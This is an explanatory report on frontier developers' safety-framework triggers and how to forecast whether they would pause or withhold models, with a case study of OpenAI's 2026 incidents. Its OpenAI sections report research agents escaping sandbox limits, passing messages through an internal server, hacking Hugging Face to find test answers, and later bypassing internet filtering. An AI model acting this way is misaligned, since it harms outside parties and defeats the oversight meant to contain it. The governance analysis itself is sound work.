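# Forecasting whether a frontier AI developer would honour a pause or withholding trigger

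## What have frontier developers promised to do when a model becomes too dangerous?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier developers, and each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. These capabilities typically include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and carrying out AI research without people.

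In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including these five, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. As a last resort, each agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, and each company was to choose its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by the following year.

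### How an if-then commitment works

The frameworks share a conditional form. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further, and must stop if it lacks them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, describe this using two measurements. A "key risk indicator" is a proxy for how dangerous the model is, and a "key control indicator" is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it cannot, the developer should, under their benchmark, pause development or deployment until it can.

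OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a level called "High" for biological risk. A model reaches it if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with preset warning scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which considers all the evidence and not only the scores. The panel can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators, or conclude that the model has reached High. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying the model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring for misuse, or limiting access to trusted users.

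The developer judges both whether the model is dangerous enough and whether the safeguards are good enough. A forecast that the developer will stop has to allow for both judgements.

A trigger is the condition that calls for a developer to pause or to withhold a model. In a pause, the developer stops some or all training or internal use of a model for safety reasons. In withholding, it finishes the model but keeps it, or its dangerous functions, from general release. Withholding costs the company the income from a product but lets its researchers keep using the model and training the next one, whereas a pause interrupts the research itself. Withholding gives considerable protection against malicious customers, but very little against a thief who copies the model from the company's servers or a model that does damage inside the company's own network. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during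 development once a model reaches "Critical", the higher of its two levels, whatever the company's plans for release.

Anthropic both withheld models and paused training in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week training delay a proactive step rather than a response to a safety risk. By that account, no trigger required the delay, so it shows that Anthropic can pause voluntarily but not what it would do if a rule required it to.

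### What the provisions require

The newest confirmed edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, effective 8 July. The newest confirmed edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. For the other three companies, the table gives 2025 editions: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Developers revise these documents often, so those three may have changed since.

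| Developer | Trigger | What must stop | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | "AI development and deployment", delayed "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of its "significant lead" |
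| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | The same | The same | Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' reduction of risk |
| OpenAI, High | A model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Deployment | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
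| OpenAI, Critical | A model opens a new route to severe harm, without precedent | "halt further development" | The same | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | General release; for some AI-research levels, large-scale internal use as well | A corporate governance body | That body accepts the written case that the model is safe |
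| Meta | A model reaches the "high" or the "critical" risk level | Release at high; development at critical | Senior leaders | Measures that bring the risk down |
| xAI | In tests, a model answers 1 in 20 or more of the requests it should refuse | Release | xAI's own staff | A rate below 1 in 20 |

OpenAI's promise for models at its Critical level is the plainest of these, and it covers all three categories the company tracks. In biology, a model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, the level includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human guidance. In AI research, one test is whether the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for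 several months.

The condition for resuming is much less clear. Read literally, OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" what would meet a Critical standard, which it could do by writing the standard down. But the framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the fairer reading is that OpenAI must both write the standard and meet it. The 2025 edition has detailed security controls for High and none for Critical. OpenAI said there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

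OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. The company does not appear to have released that version by the end of November, but it has described new practices outside the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and added that the company was working on a framework to codify this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was requiring a safety review before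 a model moved from research to internal use and again before release.

If OpenAI writes that practice into its next framework, a model will not move on until someone has made the case for it, whereas the 2025 text lets training continue unless someone finds that the model has crossed a threshold. The new rule would be stricter on paper, though OpenAI would still be the one judging the case.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. Its top tier for cyberattack has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it explicitly requires OpenAI only to withhold a model from deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, until further measures bring it down. Only the Preparedness Framework mentions halting development, and OpenAI uses that document for practices that can go beyond what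 the law requires.

Anthropic's promise is harder to trigger. Its two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines in terms of automating AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other way to meet the definition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning a doubling of the rate that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In Anthropic's example, the computing power behind a model triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Anthropic specified in the July revision that this test is not met if AI does much of the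 research but overall progress only holds steady.

Anthropic's two promises to delay leave many cases uncovered. Its plan calls for stronger protections for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, but that ability alone would not trigger either promise. Nor would either apply if one competitor with weak safeguards were close behind, because Anthropic would then be neither clearly in the lead nor competing only with careful rivals. In cases like these, it commits only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer, describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, a commitment the company removed in February 2026. The policy may soon change again, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*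 (2026) reported that Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of development.

Of the other three developers, Meta came closest to OpenAI, because the 2025 edition of its framework required it to stop development at the highest risk level. Google DeepMind's and xAI's provisions mainly concern release. Unusually, xAI gives a number, which is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the refusals.

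### How firm the wording is

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these texts in December 2025. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each of the twelve companies on every criterion, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the use of standards from older industries doesn't fully explain the low scores.

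Most of the companies left themselves discretion over major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the condition for stopping has been met, and a developer that carries on can maintain that it has not.

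These scores are a poor guide to conduct, as the scorers accept, because a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. They measure how well a reader could predict a company's decision from its published text, which in 2025 was not very well.

### Why the question calls for a forecast

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI don't give any outsider the power to order a stop. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, subject to the board. The law adds some pressure. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A government deciding whether to legislate, or an insurer pricing the risk, therefore cannot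 treat the promise as a guarantee. It needs to estimate how likely the developer is to keep the promise before the trigger is reached, while it can still take other measures.

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to supply a starting estimate. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. As an invented example, if twenty companies had promised to halt a hazardous line of work and eight did so when the time came, the base rate would be 40%. Choosing the cases is hard because frontier developers have been in this position only a few times, while older industries offer many more cases that are less similar.

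A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events they give a 20% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Establishing this takes many forecasts, so if someone gives a developer a 20% chance of pausing and it does pause, that one outcome doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

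## What would count as honouring a trigger?

Two people who bet on whether a developer will keep its promise have to agree afterwards on who won. They need to define in advance what counts as keeping it, including in awkward cases.

A developer honours a trigger if, once one of its models has reached it, the developer recognises this, leaves the trigger's terms intact, stops everything they cover, and doesn't resume until it has met the condition for doing so. It has to pass all four stages, so its chance of honouring the trigger can be much lower than its chance of passing any one stage. A hypothetical developer with an 80% chance of passing each stage it reaches would have about a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

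### How a developer can fail at each stage

Recognition is the stage where a developer can most easily fail unnoticed, because it usually runs and interprets the tests itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can discount a worrying score if it thinks the test was flawed, and can decide in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model at all. Either decision may be right, but a company could use such decisions to keep concluding that the trigger has not been met, without anyone lying. *Coordinated pausing* (2023) is a proposal for developers to stop together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. In it, Alaga and Schuett warned that developers could, intentionally or not, run tests in a way that keeps their models below the threshold.

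A strict trigger can make this worse. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped devise the first responsible scaling policies, argued in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that heavy consequences distort risk assessment. He wrote that under Anthropic's old policy, the company would constantly have had to argue in its risk reports that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the standard.

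A bet has to specify the standard of proof, because sometimes nobody knows whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic turned on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. A trigger worded "we cannot rule out the capability" would have applied throughout that period, while one worded "the model has the capability" might never have applied. With Astra, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September that it believed the model had them. Outsiders may also reach a view before the developer does. In July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company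 has...* (2026), some experts had suggested that OpenAI might already have crossed its Critical line with other models.

A developer can revise the document and still leave the trigger's terms intact. A workable test is whether the new text requires a stop in every case where the old one did. If OpenAI added the security standard for Critical models that its 2025 edition lacked, it would fill a gap in the trigger without weakening it. But small changes of wording can matter a great deal under this test. The 2023 beta edition of OpenAI's framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. A model that still scored "critical" with safeguards would have had to stay stopped under that rule, but not under a literal reading of the 2025 edition.

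A developer can also stop only some of the activities a trigger covers. Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause training and fine-tuning of the model that failed the tests, pause work on similar models, hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and publish no related research. Most frameworks are far less exact. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" does not specify whether development includes using the model inside the company or training its successor. A company could stop one training run, announce a pause, and use the idle computers for a closely related model.

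The last stage depends on who decides that the danger has passed. Alaga and Schuett distinguish a danger threshold, at which work stops, from a safety threshold, at which it resumes. They suggest setting the safety threshold higher, with a more demanding and more varied set of tests. If the two are the same, a developer whose model barely failed can adjust it until it barely passes. If the developer also grades its own tests, outsiders may have only its word that it has met the safety threshold. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October 2026 after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators that had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said they had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses.

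### The letter, the purpose and other reasons for stopping

A developer honours the letter of a trigger if it does what the words require. It honours the purpose if it keeps the model out of the covered uses until it has reduced the named risk to a level its framework allows. If OpenAI "specified" its Critical safeguards and resumed training the next day with none of them in place, it would honour the letter but not the purpose. A company might also honour the purpose but not the letter, by continuing to train a dangerous model only in a sealed laboratory and only to make it safer, when its framework required it to halt.

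People disagree about a trigger's purpose. Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped design. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards in time, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to spread agreement about the risks. On that view, a developer that finishes its safeguards early and never pauses has done what he hoped. But one commenter on his post reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. Since insiders can differ this much, a judge should infer the purpose from the harm named in the published trigger rather than from recollections of what its drafters intended.

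The letter of the commitment is a better basis for settling a bet than its purpose, because judges are more likely to agree on whether the developer followed it. They should still record whether the developer fulfilled the purpose, because governments and insurers care more about that.

A company may also stop for reasons unrelated to the trigger. It may delay a model because the model is unfinished or too expensive to run, because a government has ordered the delay, or because engineers are repairing a security hole. None of these delays shows that the company would stop when only its own promise required it to. The same is true of Anthropic's six-week training delay, which no trigger required.

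Developers often slow down for mixed reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it would slow development of its Astra model as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which is evidence that the government did not order the slowdown. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for it: the evidence about Astra, and an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the work was plainly halted for repairs, because OpenAI stopped it immediately after the break-in and restarted it one workload at a time as each became secure.

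When a developer also had another reason to stop, such as repairing broken systems, the judge has to ask whether it would have stopped as much, for as long, because of the trigger alone. The scope and length of the stop give some evidence. A stop for repairs tends to cover only the broken systems and to end when they work again. A stop made for the trigger should cover what the trigger covers, and it should continue after the repair if the developer has not yet met the trigger's own condition for resuming.

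### Six hard cases

Suppose a fictional developer has publicly promised to stop developing any model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance, and not to release it, until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. One of the developer's models then gains this ability.

In the first case, the company stops development but sells access to twelve carefully chosen banks before the testers have reported. It has broken its promise, which covered release of any kind, because the banks are paying customers. The same sale would be allowed under a trigger that covered only general release, like Google DeepMind's. It might also be allowed at OpenAI's High level, where limiting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard. Judges could reasonably differ if the banks paid nothing and were looking for flaws, since they would then be closer to testers than to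 customers. They could also differ over a company that releases the model widely but blocks its dangerous functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned something like this for Astra, releasing it broadly but reserving the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Blocking the dangerous functions can satisfy a promise to withhold them, provided the block holds, but not a promise to stop development.

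Suppose the company halts reinforcement learning but keeps fine-tuning the same model on ordinary data to improve its products. This also fails to honour the trigger, because fine-tuning is development. The next model, which is at an earlier stage of training, is a harder case. The promise mentions only "that model", so read literally, it allows the company to keep training the next one. But doing so would probably defeat the promise's purpose, because the successor is likely to have the same ability. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett would also stop similar models, though they leave open how to measure similarity. Training done only to measure or reduce the danger should not count against a developer. Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs such an exception, because it pauses fine-tuning and then recommends fine-tuning as a way to make the model safer.

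In the third case, a week before the formal test, the company raises its threshold from breaking into one well-defended system to breaking into ten. The model breaks into four. The company has not left the terms intact, because the old threshold required a stop and the new one does not. The timing makes this look worse, since engineers who use a model every day have a fair idea of what it can do before it is formally tested. A judge might be more lenient if outside experts had already shown that the old test was faulty, for example because the "well-defended" system had a published password. The company would then be correcting a mistake, and the judge should ask whether the model had reached the level that the old threshold was meant to describe.

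A company that never runs the test has also failed if the model had the ability, because it did not recognise that the model had reached the trigger. Alaga and Schuett expected that some developers would skip tests, because testing takes time and companies want to release quickly, and they suggested protected channels through which employees could report this. The judge can decide the case only if an incident, an outside test or a whistleblower later reveals the ability. Otherwise the judge has to declare the bet void, which rewards the company for not looking. One remedy is to presume that the model reached the trigger if the company skipped a test that its own framework required and a comparable model from another developer had the ability. Some judges would find this unfair, since comparable models can differ in a single skill.

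Suppose next that the company stops properly but resumes five weeks later, as soon as a rival launches a similar model. It has failed to stay stopped, because its promise had no competitor clause, which would have made the duty to stop depend on what rivals do. Resuming would comply with the letter of Anthropic's 2026 policy if the rival's launch ended Anthropic's "significant lead". OpenAI's clause is narrower. After a rival's launch, OpenAI can lower its required safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. Judges would disagree most about whether resuming was consistent with the purpose of the promise. The rival's launch does not make the first company's model safer, but it may mean that stopping no longer protects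 anyone. An early version of such a clause from METR, which Karnofsky quotes, would at least have required a company using it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

The last case is a two-day stop over a weekend when no training was scheduled. The company has honoured both the letter and the purpose of the trigger if the testers really did confirm the safeguards by Monday, and has failed if they did not. Either way, the stop is almost no evidence of willingness to pause, because the company lost nothing by stopping. However, a judge who dismissed every short stop would penalise good preparation. OpenAI says that it outlined its steps to strengthen safeguards against biological misuse in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, and a company that does this well may never need to stop for long. It is fairest to leave cases like the weekend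 stop out of a forecast of willingness, which needs cases where the company had something to lose by stopping.

### Does an open revision count?

A serious objection to the verdict on the raised threshold is that every framework says or implies that the developer may revise it. A company that openly changes a trigger through its published procedure has therefore broken no rule, and it seems wrong to class it with one that carries on in secret.

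Karnofsky makes the best case for this argument in defending Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, a change the company announced and explained. He writes that he always saw the original policy as a first version, and that anyone should expect a completely new way of managing risk to change dramatically. He argues that a rigid promise can push a company into doing something that nobody inside or outside it thinks wise when the time comes. He has very little confidence that anyone can specify in advance when pausing alone would be a good idea, because so much depends on the political climate and on whether the evidence would convince others.

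Several commenters replied that a promise you can change at any time is not a commitment. One of them argued that Anthropic's leaders would change the policy if they did not think a pause was a good idea, so their opinion was the condition that really mattered, though the policy had never stated it. Another said that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the if-then structure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers came to see the revision as a broken commitment.

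The commenters' view is better for forecasting. If openly revising a trigger counts as honouring it, a developer honours the trigger whether it stops or deletes the trigger and carries on. It fails only if it carries on without changing the document. A forecaster could then give almost any company a probability near 100%, and a government would learn nothing from the forecast about whether training would stop.

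Karnofsky could still be right that the revision was wise, and an open revision is certainly more honest than a concealed breach, but a forecast is about what the company will do, not whether it acts well. The solution is to judge the developer by the wording in force on the day the forecast opens, whatever it publishes later. Judges can then report "amended" as a separate kind of failure, so that a reader who agrees with Karnofsky can count those cases differently.

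### Model resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast event has happened. They need care. For example, in March 2024 Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened a question on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". The 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance.

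That figure combines the chance that a developer would have cause to stop with the chance that it would then stop. Suppose that pauses happen only when a model reaches a trigger. If the forecasters thought there was a 5% chance of that, then 2.5% implies that a developer would pause half the time. If they thought there was a 50% chance, it implies one time in twenty. The wording would also have been hard to apply in August 2026, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run but continued smaller-scale training. Whether that counts as pausing "all training runs above a certain size" depends on the size chosen.

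A better question is whether a named developer will honour a named trigger if one of its models reaches that trigger between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028. The table gives rules for settling this question.

| Element | Model rule |
|---|---|
| Wording | Judges use the trigger as the developer published it on 1 January 2027. They ignore later amendments, except those that require a stop in every case in which the old text did. |
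| Reaching the trigger | Judges find it more likely than not that a model had the named ability before the developer had the required safeguards. If they cannot find this, the question is void. |
| Scope | The developer stops everything the wording covers. "Development" means any training that could make the model more capable, and includes successors built from it. Work done only to test or reduce the danger may continue. |
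| Start | The stop begins within 14 days of the developer obtaining the evidence that persuades the judges. |
| Minimum duration | The stop lasts at least 30 days and until the developer satisfies the condition for resuming. If outside reviewers confirm that it did so sooner, the question is void. |
| Reason | The developer names the trigger in a dated document written at the time. If a government orders the stop before the developer has decided, the question is void. |
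| Evidence | Judges accept the developer's publications, official records, reports by outside evaluators with access, and leaked documents that two news organisations have authenticated. An anonymous claim is not enough on its own. |
| Deadline | Judges rule by 31 December 2029, a year after the last date for reaching the trigger, because evidence may surface late. |
| Judges | Three people, whom both sides of the bet name before it opens and who have no financial interest in any developer, decide by majority. They publish their reasons and give a separate verdict on the purpose. |

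The numbers are choices, and some could change the result. OpenAI's two-week pause alone would fall short of the 30-day minimum, but a stop as long as Anthropic's six-week delay would meet it. A shorter minimum would count more stops that barely affected the developer, and a longer one would void more cases in which the developer had simply worked fast. The rule on successors is stricter than the wording of some triggers, so a forecaster who wants a purely literal bet would need to remove it before the question opens.

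## What did OpenAI do when its models neared its Critical threshold?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models several times, and in September it declared that one of them, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised in the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model, and this is the closest any developer has come to a real test of such a promise.

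### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, meaning that each copy used software tools to work through a long task by itself. In many of these tasks, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them got round both restrictions through an internal server that supplied software packages. They left messages there for other agents and used the server's connection to reach the internet.

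One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a failure of the server in early July did not know how much it mattered, so they had the server rebuilt and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July the agents had found new ways out. They were taking a test that included tasks no OpenAI model had solved, with weaker safeguards than the company's public products have. Some agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

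OpenAI then stopped every run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also quarantined the research model that had done most of the damage. It took these steps in response to an incident, not because it had found a model to be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier safety pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed.

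### Had a model already crossed the line?

Critics told Fortune in July that the models in this break-in seemed to have already passed OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed out that the agents had worked on their own over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

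Johnson accepted that the part of the threshold about exploiting unknown flaws leaves room for dispute, because it covers flaws "of all severity levels" and those in this case may not have been serious enough. But a model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The critics have a better case on the condition about new attacks, because the agents worked out a route into another company without guidance. The critics' reading is the more natural one, unless Hugging Face's defences were too weak for it to count as a well-defended target. One could object that the threshold describes what a single model can do, whereas these agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any could have alone. But most of the damage came from copies of one model, and a thief who stole that model could run many copies too.

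OpenAI evidently disagreed. It later called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, and its August account of the break-in gives no rating for the research model. If the critics are right, OpenAI failed at the recognition stage, though this would have made little difference to that model, which was in quarantine anyway.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity and critics said OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model acting deceptively inside the company. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. In both disputes, OpenAI followed the less demanding interpretation of its rules.

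### Astra and the August slowdown

Astra had no part in the break-in. After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was good conduct at the recognition stage, because a company looking for an excuse to carry on could have waited for proof, and OpenAI did not reach a firm finding for another 25 days.

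In the meantime, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It let the rest continue under closer monitoring. The table shows the position as OpenAI described it between 7 August and 1 September. The last row comes from *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

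| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Stopped it for two weeks after the break-in | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Stopped it from 7 August | Piece by piece, with a "significant number" of workloads still stopped on 18 August |
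| Astra work that met the requirements | Let it continue | Did not stop |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it back | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Other research and work on customer products | Let it continue | Did not stop |

The Critical threshold cannot have caused the two-week pause, which received most of the attention. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the two weeks were over and it had already moved on to smaller-scale training. The pause must therefore have begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems.

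The framework is a more plausible cause of the stops that began on 7 August, because OpenAI cited the finding about Astra as its reason for applying its strictest security requirements to Astra work. The hold on the largest run had mixed causes, and OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before going ahead.

OpenAI passed the stage that tests whether a developer leaves its terms intact, because the rewrite of its safety rules described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) does not appear to have taken effect before Astra's release.

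OpenAI did less well at stopping everything the terms covered. A promise to "halt further development" would ordinarily cover all training that makes the model more capable, but some Astra training continued throughout. On 7 August, OpenAI presented its measures as a way to continue carefully, describing them as steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely".

OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It had found only that Astra might be Critical, so on a strict reading the halt was not yet due. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" its Critical safeguards, and OpenAI could claim that the requirements it announced on 7 August specified them. Both defences fit the wording, but together they make the promise very weak, because a developer could draw up its standards in the days between suspecting that a model is Critical and saying so, and then never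 have to halt.

### Who decided that Astra was safe enough?

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards were already good enough for release. OpenAI never publicly held that Astra was Critical while its safeguards fell short, which is the situation the promise to halt was written for.

The evidence that Astra was Critical was substantial. Working with experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's evidence on the safeguards came mainly from comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also simulated the July test with decoy systems that a cheating model might attack. Sol,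 without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve forbidden requests, so much depended on the separate filters around the model.

OpenAI made the judgement itself, as its framework sets out. It had said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but it did not make the restart or the release depend on their approval.

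OpenAI said that it restarted its largest run on 28 August only after new safety and security requirements were in place. It is less clear whether it had specified the required standards before it resumed training earlier that month. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, but the two-week pause was already over.

The nearest thing to a published Critical standard is a passage in the post of 1 September, which appeared four days after the largest run restarted. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The passage states these aims but gives no measurements that outsiders could use to check whether OpenAI had achieved them.

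OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It restricted the model's advanced cybersecurity functions, as planned, and intended to give people who defend computer systems access to them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient, so the release broke no promise if OpenAI judged the safeguards correctly.

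### The September escape

Some evidence about that judgement soon emerged, at least for the safeguards used in training. On 20 September, an agent in training was looking for information about a blog post's author. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of web-address lookups and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot. This account comes from OpenAI's own incident report, as covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

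OpenAI's incident report dates the start of the pause to 20 September. Its October post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also gives 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, which appears to be a mistake.

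OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming, in which testers try to break through the defences. This pause was wider than any in August and had clearer conditions for ending. OpenAI also said that it would never resume training the model involved, although the training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly.

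The first response was slower. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, staff took about five times as long as expected.

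OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the agent did much less harm than those in July. But it happened 23 days after the largest run had restarted, and OpenAI found more problems during the pause that followed. After the July break-in, OpenAI had cut many of the routes by which a model in training could reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the red-teaming agents OpenAI used in September found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. Many of those weaknesses were presumably there on 28 August, when OpenAI judged its training environment safe enough for the largest run.

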